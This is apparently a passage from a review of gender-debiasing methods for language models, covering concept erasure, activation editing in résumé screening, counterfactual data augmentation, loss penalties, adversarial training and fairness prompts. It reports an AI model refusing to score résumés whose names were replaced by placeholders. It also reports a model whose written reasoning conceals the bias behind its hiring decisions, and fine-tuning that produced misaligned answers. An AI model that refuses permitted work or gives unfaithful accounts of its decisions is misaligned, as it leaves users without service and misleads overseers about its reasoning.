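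Accuracy near chance shows only that the probes tested could not recover gender. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold gender in encrypted form, and removing it would require either breaking the encryption or destroying other information.

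### What perfect erasure must cost

Suppose a method did block every possible probe. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much other information could survive. Let A be gender, X the original representation and Z the erased one. The entropy H(X) is the amount of uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once gender is known. I(Z; X) is the amount of information that Z contains about X. Perfect erasure means I(Z; A) = 0, and then

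I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|A)

The proof uses the fact that Z is computed from X alone, so knowing A as well as X reveals nothing more about Z. The information Z contains about X therefore equals the information it contains about A, which is zero, plus the information it contains about X once A is known. The second part cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

Take 100 women and 100 men who are all either nurses or captains. Ninety of the women are nurses and ten are captains, while ten of the men are nurses and ninety are captains. The two jobs are equally common, so someone's job is worth 1 bit. Once gender is known, the uncertainty about the job is

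H(X|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

Erasing gender perfectly can therefore leave at most 0.469 bits of the original 1 bit of information about the job. The rest must be removed because knowing the job would help someone guess the gender.

This is an upper bound, and a method may preserve much less information. If the representation contains only the job, no information can survive. Suppose a method gives some label to a fraction p of nurses and a fraction q of captains. The label then goes to 0.9p + 0.1q of the women and 0.1p + 0.9q of the men. These are equal only if p = q, and then the label carries no information about the job. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that X has more possible values than A, whereas here both have two.

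A representation that also includes gender allows a better solution. The method can keep the job label for ten women and ten men in each profession, and write "unknown" for the other 80 women and 80 men. Women and men then have the same mix of labels. Keeping the labels of 40 of the 200 people preserves 0.2 bits of information about the job, the most any erasure method can preserve in this example. A classifier that used those labels and guessed the other jobs would be right about 60% of the time overall, compared with 100% before erasure.

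Real professions are usually less divided by gender than this, so erasing gender removes less information about them. But some loss is unavoidable with any method when profession and gender are related. Linear methods such as LEACE can keep more information because nonlinear probes can still detect gender after they are applied.

### Valid associations lost

Erasure removes some gender information that belongs to a word's definition. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCAR*, tested this with a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Using ordinary GloVe vectors, the program assigned a 97% probability that "A woman sold a watch" follows from "A matriarch sold a watch". After the researchers projected out the gender direction, that probability fell to 16%, and "neither" became the most probable answer.

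An alternative, OSCaR, separates gender from occupation without deleting either. It finds a gender direction from "he" and "she" and an occupation direction from a list of jobs, then rotates one until the two are at right angles. If they start 70 degrees apart, the rotated direction turns by 20 degrees. A word vector halfway between them turns by 10 degrees, and one along the fixed direction does not move. The rotation changes only the part of each vector that lies in the plane containing the two directions.

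Dev and colleagues built about 47,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows because of a gender definition, such as "lady" and "woman", and as many in which it contradicts the first, such as "lady" and "man". They also used 1.9 million pairs that test for stereotypes. For example, "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a bagel", so the right answer is neutral. With GloVe vectors, the program gave these shares of correct answers:

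| Method | Follows by definition | Contradicts by definition | Neutral on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 88.8% | 29.6% |
| Projection, 1 direction | 86.5% | 71.3% | 39.7% |
| INLP | 79.3% | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| OSCaR | 91.1% | 75.9% | 41.4% |

INLP removed the most stereotyping but also the most valid information. OSCaR was slightly better than a single projection at removing stereotyping and at keeping valid information, but the model still answered most of the stereotype questions incorrectly.

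The trade-off was much weaker in RoBERTa, a contextual model similar to BERT. OSCaR raised its share of neutral answers from 32.1% to 58.8%, and its answers about definitions stayed at least as accurate. Dev and colleagues edited only the model's first layer and then trained the whole model on the task, so later layers could have kept or relearned what "matriarch" means. The large losses with GloVe may therefore exaggerate the damage a similar edit would do to a modern model.

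### Editing a model that screens résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, report the strongest results in favour of editing representations. They asked language models to act as recruiters and decide whether to interview candidates. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest that the candidate was a woman or a man, and Black or white. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

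In this simple test, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details: a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some tests, an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same instructions no longer prevented bias. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Deleting the passages about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

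The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name flipped the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations, the representations inside the model as it runs, of four models with openly available weights. They first ran each model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At every layer, they calculated the average activation for women and for men, took the difference, and scaled it to get a gender direction u of length 1. They also found the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction. During screening, they changed every activation v at every layer to

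new v = v − (v · u − b)u

This gives every activation the same component along u, halfway between the female and male averages. The researchers did the same for race. Moving activations to the midpoint was less disruptive than setting the component to zero, which badly damaged the two Gemma 3 models in early trials.

After the edit, gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés, with different companies and prompts. Scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In tests where the unedited models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

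The evidence is stronger for race than for gender. The paper's main results concern race, and it describes the gender results as similar but generally smaller. In one of the most impressive tests, the edit reduced bias when a résumé revealed race through membership of a college's alumni network instead of a name, but this test did not cover gender. The simulation left out detailed job descriptions, and the researchers could not edit commercial models such as GPT-4o because the method requires access to a model's internal numbers. A model's internal estimate of a candidate could also be biased without changing the interview decision. Fuentes and Mueller would still count this as bias, but interview rates would not reveal it.

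Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop gender from affecting one decision, not to remove every trace of it, and they note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving. Linear editing may be enough for that purpose if the model relies mainly on the gender direction when it chooses whom to interview, even if a nonlinear probe could still recover gender. Keeping the rest of the model fixed also helped. In the LEACE experiment, retraining the profession classifier brought back much of the gender gap, so an employer who trained an edited model further on past hiring decisions would need to test it again.

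## Rebalancing the training text

Instead of editing a model's representations, developers can change its training text or how much each part of the text counts. Reweighting gives some examples more influence than others. Resampling drops or repeats examples. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. All three can balance how often "nurse" occurs with "she" and "he", but only swapping also makes the other words in those sentences occur equally often with each pronoun.

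### Reweighting and resampling

Suppose "nurse" occurs with "she" in 900 sentences of the training text and with "he" in 100. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss. The loss for a sentence xᵢ, written ℓ(xᵢ, θ), is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words that actually occur in it. Reweighting multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight wᵢ:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, θ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

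In ordinary training, every weight is 1. To balance the pronouns, a developer can give each "she" sentence a weight of 5/9 and each "he" sentence a weight of 5, so that each group's weights add up to 500. If nothing else in the sentences helps predict the pronoun, the model with the lowest loss will give "she" a probability of 0.5 for a nurse instead of 0.9.

Resampling balances the pronouns by changing the number of sentences. The developer can drop 800 of the "she" sentences, which discards most of the text about nurses, or include each "he" sentence nine times, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

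Neither method changes the wording of any sentence. Suppose "caring" appears in 270 of the "she" sentences (30%) and 10 of the "he" sentences (10%). Those percentages stay the same, so the model can still learn that female nurses are more caring. Because of reporting bias, many of the "he" sentences may be about how unusual male nurses are, and rebalancing gives those sentences more weight.

An experiment on photographs suggests how much such leftovers matter. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, used COCO, a collection of images labelled with the objects they contain, and imSitu, whose images are labelled with activities such as cooking. They removed images until every label y satisfied

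1/α < (images of men with y) / (images of women with y) < α

With α = 3, neither gender can be three times as common as the other. An α close to 1 requires nearly equal numbers of each. This was easy in imSitu, where each image has one label. Most COCO images show several objects, so removing an image to balance one object can unbalance another, and the lowest α the researchers reached was 1.08. Sentences pose the same problem because each contains many words.

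Wang and colleagues then trained networks to predict the labels and tested for bias amplification, which means that a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data. A second program tried to guess each person's gender from the network's predictions alone. Amplification is the difference

Δ = λ_M − λ_D

where λ_M is the program's accuracy when it sees the network's predictions. λ_D is its accuracy when it sees the true labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the predictions.

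| Images | λ_D (true labels with errors) | λ_M (network's predictions) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 points |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the network's predictions still revealed it, and amplification was as large as before. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it. The second program received the network's detailed scores for every label but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and detailed scores can carry more information. This difference in detail would not explain why balancing failed to shrink the gap.

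Wang and colleagues' explanation is that images contain features nobody labelled. Suppose a collection has 400 images, with equal numbers of women and men cooking:

| People in the image | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 60 | 40 |
| Men cooking | 40 | 60 |
| Women doing something else | 30 | 70 |
| Men doing something else | 10 | 90 |

Children appear more often with women than with men, and more often with cooking than with other activities. A network that identified cooking only by the presence of children would label 140 images as cooking, 90 of women and 50 of men. Women would then make up 64% of the people it labeled as cooking, although the true figure is 50%. Words such as "caring" can have the same effect in a reweighted text about nurses.

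Gender counts in training data can also be a poor guide to a model's output. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared speech translation models with their training data, which leaned masculine, and found that none closely followed the data's gender counts for individual terms. Equalising the counts for a term may therefore not equalise the translations.

### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with words like "caring" by adding a gender-swapped copy of the whole training text to the original. A program makes the copy by replacing each gendered word with its partner from a list of 124 pairs, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen".

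Let C(w, she) be the number of sentences that contain both "she" and some word w that is not on the list. After augmentation, the count is

C′(w, she) = C(w, she) + C(w, he) = C′(w, he)

For "nurse", this gives 900 + 100 = 1,000 sentences with each pronoun. The equation holds for every unlisted word, so 280 of the sentences about nurses that contain "caring" now have "she" and 280 have "he".

The list of swapped words does not include names. Suppose 300 of the original sentences about nurses contain a woman's name and 20 contain a man's. The copies keep those names, so the totals become 600 and 40, which is still 15 to 1. The copy of "Mary said she was a nurse" reads "Mary said he was a nurse", which may weaken the link between "Mary" and "she" but not the link between "Mary" and "nurse". Other gender cues missing from the list, such as "maternity", also stay as skewed as before. Associations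 between neutral words remain too, because "nurse" and "receptionist" share just as many contexts in the copy as in the original.

Lu and colleagues' improved version avoided mismatched names by not swapping words that refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out that this can make the bias worse. If a text calls Tom an executive and refers to him as "he", the program adds an unchanged copy of the passage, so "he" and "executive" occur together twice as often as before.

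Their solution is to swap names as well, using American records of babies' first names and genders. A matching algorithm pairs 2,500 names for each gender by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching only by frequency might pair "John" with "Taylor", which many men are also called, and some male Taylors would become Johns. Matching only by gender might pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in passages originally about men called James, and would become a new sign of a masculine context. A separate program checks whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" are being used as names.

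Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replaced copying with random substitution. Adding a swapped copy doubles the text and makes its statistics unnatural, since nearly every word then occurs an even number of times. Their program instead selects each document with probability 0.5, swaps all the gendered words in the selected documents, and leaves the rest unchanged. The text stays the same length, and "nurse" occurs, on average, in 500 sentences with each pronoun.

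They trained word2vec on news articles and on Wikipedia and applied the WEAT, the association test in which 0 means no difference between the genders:

| Text and test | Original | Swapped copies | Random substitution, with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, mathematics and arts | 1.32 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| News, science and arts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| News, career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
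| Wikipedia, mathematics and arts | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Wikipedia, science and arts | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

Plain swapping did not reduce bias on the career and family test, as expected, because that test uses first names to represent gender. Swapping names reduced bias on every test in the table, but most of the bias remained on Wikipedia.

Swapping names also weakened the clustering of stereotyped words by gender, which survives hard debiasing. A measure of how closely the clusters match gender fell by 58% on the news text and 39% on Wikipedia, while the versions of swapping that ignored names reduced it much less. But a classifier could still recover the original gender association of Wikipedia words with 88.9% accuracy. As with the hard-debiased vectors, some of that accuracy may reflect topic.

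Swapping preserves definitional gender better than hard debiasing does. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news text, the error rate was 9.3% with the original vectors and 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing. Swapping brought it slightly below 9.3%. This makes sense, since a swapped text still uses "niece" for girls and "nephew" for boys.

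### False sentences and broken grammar

Swapping gendered words makes some sentences false or absurd. "She needs to see a gynecologist" becomes "He needs to see a gynecologist", which is rarely true. "Breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male counterparts, so a program that swaps only the words around them produces sentences about men breastfeeding. If the program also swaps names, a sentence about Marie Curie becomes one about a male physicist who never existed. If it leaves names alone, the sentence describes Marie Curie as a man.

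Swapping gendered words in training text creates a dilemma over names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that leaving names alone can produce semantically incorrect sentences, and that anonymising them is an incomplete fix because the texts a system reads in use will contain names. But swapping every name introduces errors into biography and history. These errors matter more for a model that answers questions than for a set of word vectors, because a language model learns facts from the same sentences that teach it stereotypes.

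The word list can introduce bias of its own. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this treats "manager" as a word for a man, although it has become neutral. Lists of pairs also leave out people who are neither women nor men.

In languages with grammatical gender, replacing one word often makes the sentence ungrammatical. In Spanish, "the new nurse is tired" is "el enfermero nuevo está cansado" if the nurse is a man. Changing only the noun to its feminine form gives "el enfermera nuevo está cansado", which is ungrammatical. The correct version, "la enfermera nueva está cansada", also changes the article and both adjectives.

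Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) developed a program that changes a noun's gender and corrects the grammar of the rest of the sentence. It uses a diagram of which words depend on which to find those that must agree with the noun, then produces the right form of each from its dictionary form. The result is grammatical, but the swap can still change the meaning. For example, if the French phrase "les étudiants" refers to a mixed group of students, changing it to "les étudiantes" makes them all women.

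### Tests on pretrained models

Researchers soon tried swapping on models such as BERT. Some added swapped text to the data before pretraining, and others trained a finished model further on swapped text. Further training can use both versions of each sentence or only the swapped ones. In the nurse example, the swapped sentences alone would contain 900 with "he" and 100 with "she". This reverse skew is meant to counteract what the model has already learned.

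Webster and colleagues (2020) studied both swapping and higher dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training so that the model relies less on any one association. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, compared these methods with their own, which used as few as ten examples. They chose the passages where BERT's predictions were most skewed by gender, replaced "he" with "he or she", "boy" with "either girl or boy", and so on, then trained BERT further on the results.

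Two tests measured how often BERT preferred a stereotyped option, with 50% meaning no preference. A third score measured how often it preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one:

| Method | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Meaningful word preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 57.3% | 84.2% |
| Swapping, 100 examples | 60.0% | 56.1% | 83.5% |
| Dropout, 100 examples | 60.5% | 56.0% | 83.8% |
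| "He or she", 10 examples | 59.4% | 54.6% | 80.3% |
| "He or she", 100 examples | 58.0% | 54.5% | 78.7% |

Ten examples reduced BERT's measured bias more than a hundred swapped ones, but the reduction was small and BERT became worse at predicting words. The comparison also disadvantages swapping and dropout, which Webster and colleagues designed for far more text. In the published examples, BERT's completions often changed from "she" to "he" instead of becoming neutral. One debiased completion begins "Being a father is not easy". Thakur and colleagues warn against applying such blunt substitutions to a whole dataset, and they don't claim to have reduced bias in practical tasks.

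Adding swapped text before pretraining is a better test, but it takes a lot of computing time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, estimate that pretraining even a simple BERT-style model takes over 500 hours on a graphics processor. They used a small model that trains in just over 30 hours on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Words for men made up 2.07% of this text and words for women 1.03%. They first checked that the small model responded to existing debiasing methods much as BERT does.

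Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the text about 59% longer. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias score ended clearly lower. To test whether the extra text alone could explain this, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates added instead. That model lost as much language ability, but its bias fell only slightly. So the benefit came mainly from the swapping, at least on tests that measure preferences between sentences.

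The loss of language ability may arise because swapped sentences don't resemble ordinary text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) therefore had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context. They then had the model they wanted to debias reword each rewritten sentence several times, and discarded the sentences whose rewordings varied most in meaning, reasoning that a small model would struggle to learn from them.

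Further training on the remaining sentences reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved language ability. However, the larger model could write its own stereotypes into the new context. For example, a sentence about a male nurse might gain a detail about physical strength, and it would then no longer be a true counterpart to the original.

Parihar and colleagues tested five models, the largest of which, Llama 3.2 1B, has about a billion parameters and is very small compared with current assistants. A large model has been trained on far more text linking nurses with women, so a modest set of swapped sentences may have less effect on it. But a large model may also generalise better from a few examples, so results from small models don't show whether the method would work better or worse on large ones.

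### Deleting examples

Instead of adding counterexamples, a developer could delete the examples that seem responsible for an unwanted behaviour. For larger models, there is more evidence about deleting examples than about adding them, but it doesn't concern gender.

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They gave it a shortened version of fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer like an assistant by imitating examples. They then chose seven behaviours, none of which involved gender. These included using bold type, giving both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

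Several methods ranked the 25,000 training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each behaviour. One had another AI model read and score every example, and another used probes. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25%, repeated the fine-tuning and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted removal worked well only for refusal. Removing the top 10% didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours.

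The ranking methods did work when the cause was concentrated in part of the training data. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. Removing the 6,000 examples that the AI judge scored worst cut this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 13.9%.

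Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning examples would bring that character out. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research supports this by noting that much of the text used late in OLMo's earlier training resembles the fine-tuning examples. When Rosser and Lee started from a version that had not been trained on this text, filtering worked somewhat better.

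Readers objected to the title of their post. One called it mildly misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the work wasn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that removing all bold type from the training examples did not make the model use it less. The reader's quick replication suggested that removing it from the right examples did help, though the reader cautioned that the replication might be flawed.

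Filtering pretraining data can work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments on an unwanted subject from the pretraining text. Models with 1.8 billion parameters then needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the subject, and the effect grew with scale.

Replacing examples may also work where deleting them fails. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, studied a Gemini model that often denied that the year was 2026. The model was trained on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. About 7% of these prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and substituting answers from other companies' models eliminated the denials.

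If gender works the same way, adding sentences about male nurses should reduce bias more than deleting sentences about female ones. Yahia and colleagues' finding that models learn stereotypes early in pretraining also suggests that filtering the fine-tuning examples would come too late. But filtering pretraining text for gender would be much harder than filtering it for a subject. The sentences that link nurses with women are mostly true, harmless and useful for learning what nurses do. Removing them all would delete 900 of the 1,000 sentences about nurses in the example above.

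## Constraining training and outputs

A developer can also leave the training text alone and restrict what the model does with it. Some constraints penalize skewed predictions during training, while others adjust the predictions afterward. A user can also ask a chat model for fair answers.

### Penalising unequal probabilities

Adding a penalty to the training loss makes gender skew count as an error, just as a bad prediction does. GN-GloVe does this for word vectors, and Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, did it for a model's predictions. At each position in the text, their penalty is

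L_B = (1/G) Σᵢ |log(p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ))|

G is the number of word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "actress" and "actor", and p(fᵢ) and p(mᵢ) are the probabilities that the model gives the two words of pair i. A pair with equal probabilities adds nothing to the penalty. If "she" has a probability of 0.09 and "he" 0.01, the pair contributes log 9, or about 2.2. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ penalises skew more heavily.

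Qian and colleagues trained small models on Daily Mail articles and measured two kinds of bias. Occupation bias is the average size of the same log ratio after openings such as "The doctor is a". Co-occurrence bias compares how often neutral words appear near words for women and near words for men in text the model generates. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text.

| Training | Occupation bias | Co-occurrence bias | Perplexity |
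|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.447 | 0.531 | 117.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 118.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 121.0 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.703 | 0.208 | 118.0 |
| Swapped copies and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 118.0 |

The light penalty cut occupation bias by 92% but co-occurrence bias by only 7%. Occupation bias fell because it is almost the same quantity as the penalty, but the words the model wrote around "she" and "he" hardly changed. The heavier penalty reduced both biases. Swapping left about half the occupation bias, even though the swapped text treats the paired words identically.

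The penalty pushes "he" and "she" towards equal probability even where the context settles the gender, as it does after "My sister said that". Qian and colleagues suggest developing a version that accounts for context. They also point out that the penalty does not cover words with no counterpart of the other gender, such as "pregnant".

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised the gender component of the model's word vectors. Increasing the weight of the penalty reduced bias up to a point, beyond which the model became unstable. When Qian and colleagues tried the method on their own data, occupation bias rose from 1.447 to 1.861.

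### Training against an adversary

A penalty needs a formula for bias. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess gender from the first network's output. The first network, the predictor, learns to do its task while making the adversary fail. In the version by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, each training step moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

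∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The first term improves the predictions. The middle term removes the part of that change that lies along the adversary's gradient, so the predictor cannot improve by helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary worse, and α sets how strongly.

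The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the method aims for. If the adversary sees only the prediction, it fails when women and men receive the same mix of predictions. If it also sees the right answer, it fails when the predictor makes each kind of error equally often for women and men. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal error rates in a program that uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year:

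| Result | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women identified | 325 of 590 (55.1%) | 327 of 590 (55.4%) |
| High-earning men identified | 2,062 of 3,256 (63.3%) | 1,840 of 3,256 (56.5%) |
| Other women labelled high earners | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 of 4,831 (6.5%) |
| Other men labelled high earners | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 of 7,604 (7.0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |

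The gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1, but the model identified only two more high-earning women. The rest of the reduction came from missing 222 more high-earning men. A bank that lent money based on these predictions could report nearly equal error rates while turning away more good customers than before.

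Zhang and colleagues proved that adversarial training achieves the chosen kind of fairness if both networks converge and the adversary is strong enough. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions and that the training is "hard to get right". *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a different debiasing method, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to use even as a comparison.

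An adversary may also fail because it is weak. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that the method reduces demographic information in a text model's representations but may not remove it completely. It warns that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and recommends testing with a separately trained classifier.

### Limits on a batch of predictions

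A constraint can also act after training, when a program chooses its answers. The best-known example comes from labeling images rather than text. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied one program that names the activity in a photograph and who is doing it, and another that lists the objects. Both amplified the bias in their training data. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 84% of the first program's predictions for cooking.

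Zhao and colleagues had the program choose labels for all the photographs together:

maximise Σᵢ f(yᵢ, i)

subject to b − γ ≤ M / (M + W) ≤ b + γ for each activity

Here f(yᵢ, i) is the program's score for giving photograph i the labels yᵢ. M and W are the numbers of men and women it labels as doing the activity, b is men's share in the training data, and γ is the permitted margin, which the researchers set at 5 percentage points.

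Solving this exactly is hard because each limit involves every photograph. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique for such problems, turns each limit j into a price λⱼ:

L = Σᵢ f(yᵢ, i) − Σⱼ λⱼ × (excess over limit j)

The excess is negative when the total is below the limit. All penalties start at zero. The program labels each photograph separately, choosing the labels with the highest score after penalties are applied. It then raises the penalty for every limit it has exceeded, lowers the others (never below zero), and labels the photographs again. It stops when all the limits are met or after 100 rounds.

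In a hypothetical batch of 100 photographs of cooking, with the percentages from the real case, the program labels 84 cooks as women. The limit is 66 + 5 = 71, so at least 13 of these labels must change to "man". A cook keeps the label "woman" only if the score for "woman" exceeds the score for "man" by more than the penalty λ. The labels with the smallest leads therefore change first, whether they are right or wrong.

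Suppose 66 of the cooks are women, and the program labelled all of them correctly but also labelled 18 men as women. To meet the quota, it changes the 13 least confident of these labels. If they belong to six of the men and seven women, the program now mislabels 12 men and seven women, so the number of errors rises from 18 to 19 and seven women lose a correct label. If all 13 had been men, only five errors would remain, but the constraint would be satisfied equally well in both cases.

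On the test photographs, the method cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, 102 activities and 16 objects were still outside the margin, down from 149 and 38, respectively. In the paper's cooking example, women's share fell only from 84% to 80%.

Even if the method had fully succeeded, women would still have made up about two-thirds of the cooks, because it aimed to match the skew in the training data. The method also has to count over a large batch of cases, but a chatbot answers one request at a time.

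### Adjusting text word by word

Self-Debias, which Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, introduced, works on a single piece of text. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word w twice, once after the text so far, x, and once with a prefix in front of it: "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". A word that the prefix makes more likely is suspect:

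Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | prefix, x)

new p(w | x) ∝ α(Δ(w)) × p(w | x)

The factor α is 1 if Δ is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative. Words with a negative Δ therefore become less likely, while the other words keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

Schick and colleagues give two reasons for asking a model for discriminatory text in order to avoid it, instead of directly asking for text that isn't discriminatory. Language models of the time handled "not" badly, and a direct request also changes the subject. A text introduced as "not racist" is likely to concern racism, so the request would make a sentence about the weather less probable.

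On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, where 50% again means no preference, Self-Debias lowered BERT's score from 58.0% to 51.9%. It had less effect on a larger BERT (55.3% to 54.2%). Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* and found Self-Debias the strongest on bias tests, though it leaves the model's parameters and representations unchanged.

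The formula is not designed to stop when the pronouns become equally likely. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.2 after "The nurse said that", and the prefix changes these to 0.7 and 0.1. With λ = 10, the method multiplies the probability of "she" by about 0.37, which leaves the pronouns nearly equal. With λ = 50, the setting for the CrowS-Pairs test, the probability of "she" falls almost to zero. If the model does not associate "she" with discrimination in this sentence, the method changes nothing.

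### Asking for fairness in the prompt

People who use a commercial model online usually can't edit it, but they can instruct it to be fair, and today's assistants follow instructions much better than the models of 2021. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions prevented bias in simple hiring tests but not in realistic ones.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under matched men's and women's names. Women's names raised the score by 0.162 points on average. When the researchers added an instruction in Japanese to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the advantage for women's names was still 0.137 points.

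The instruction's estimated effect was a reduction in bias of 0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction may therefore have done nothing or removed up to about 40% of the bias. The researchers tried only one wording.

Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily removed almost the whole effect, because it made the men's and women's versions identical. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders.

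Hiding the name is less effective when other words suggest gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 300 résumés either a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns, and combined each with descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Descriptions more typical of men raised the models' salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, whichever name the résumé had.

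Keita and colleagues also compared prompts that assigned the model one of two roles, an ordinary recruiter with no training in avoiding bias or a senior expert trained in fairness. The expert role widened the gender gap in salaries for some models and narrowed it for others. The roles also differed in experience and working methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness training.

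A prompt can specify numbers instead, such as 90% of answers about men. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried this with four small open models, asking each one 100 times for a worker in a given occupation. On average across targets for gender, race and sentiment, all four models were further from the target with the instruction than without it. One likely reason is that each request is separate. The model cannot see its other 99 answers, so it can meet the target only by choosing at random in the right proportions.

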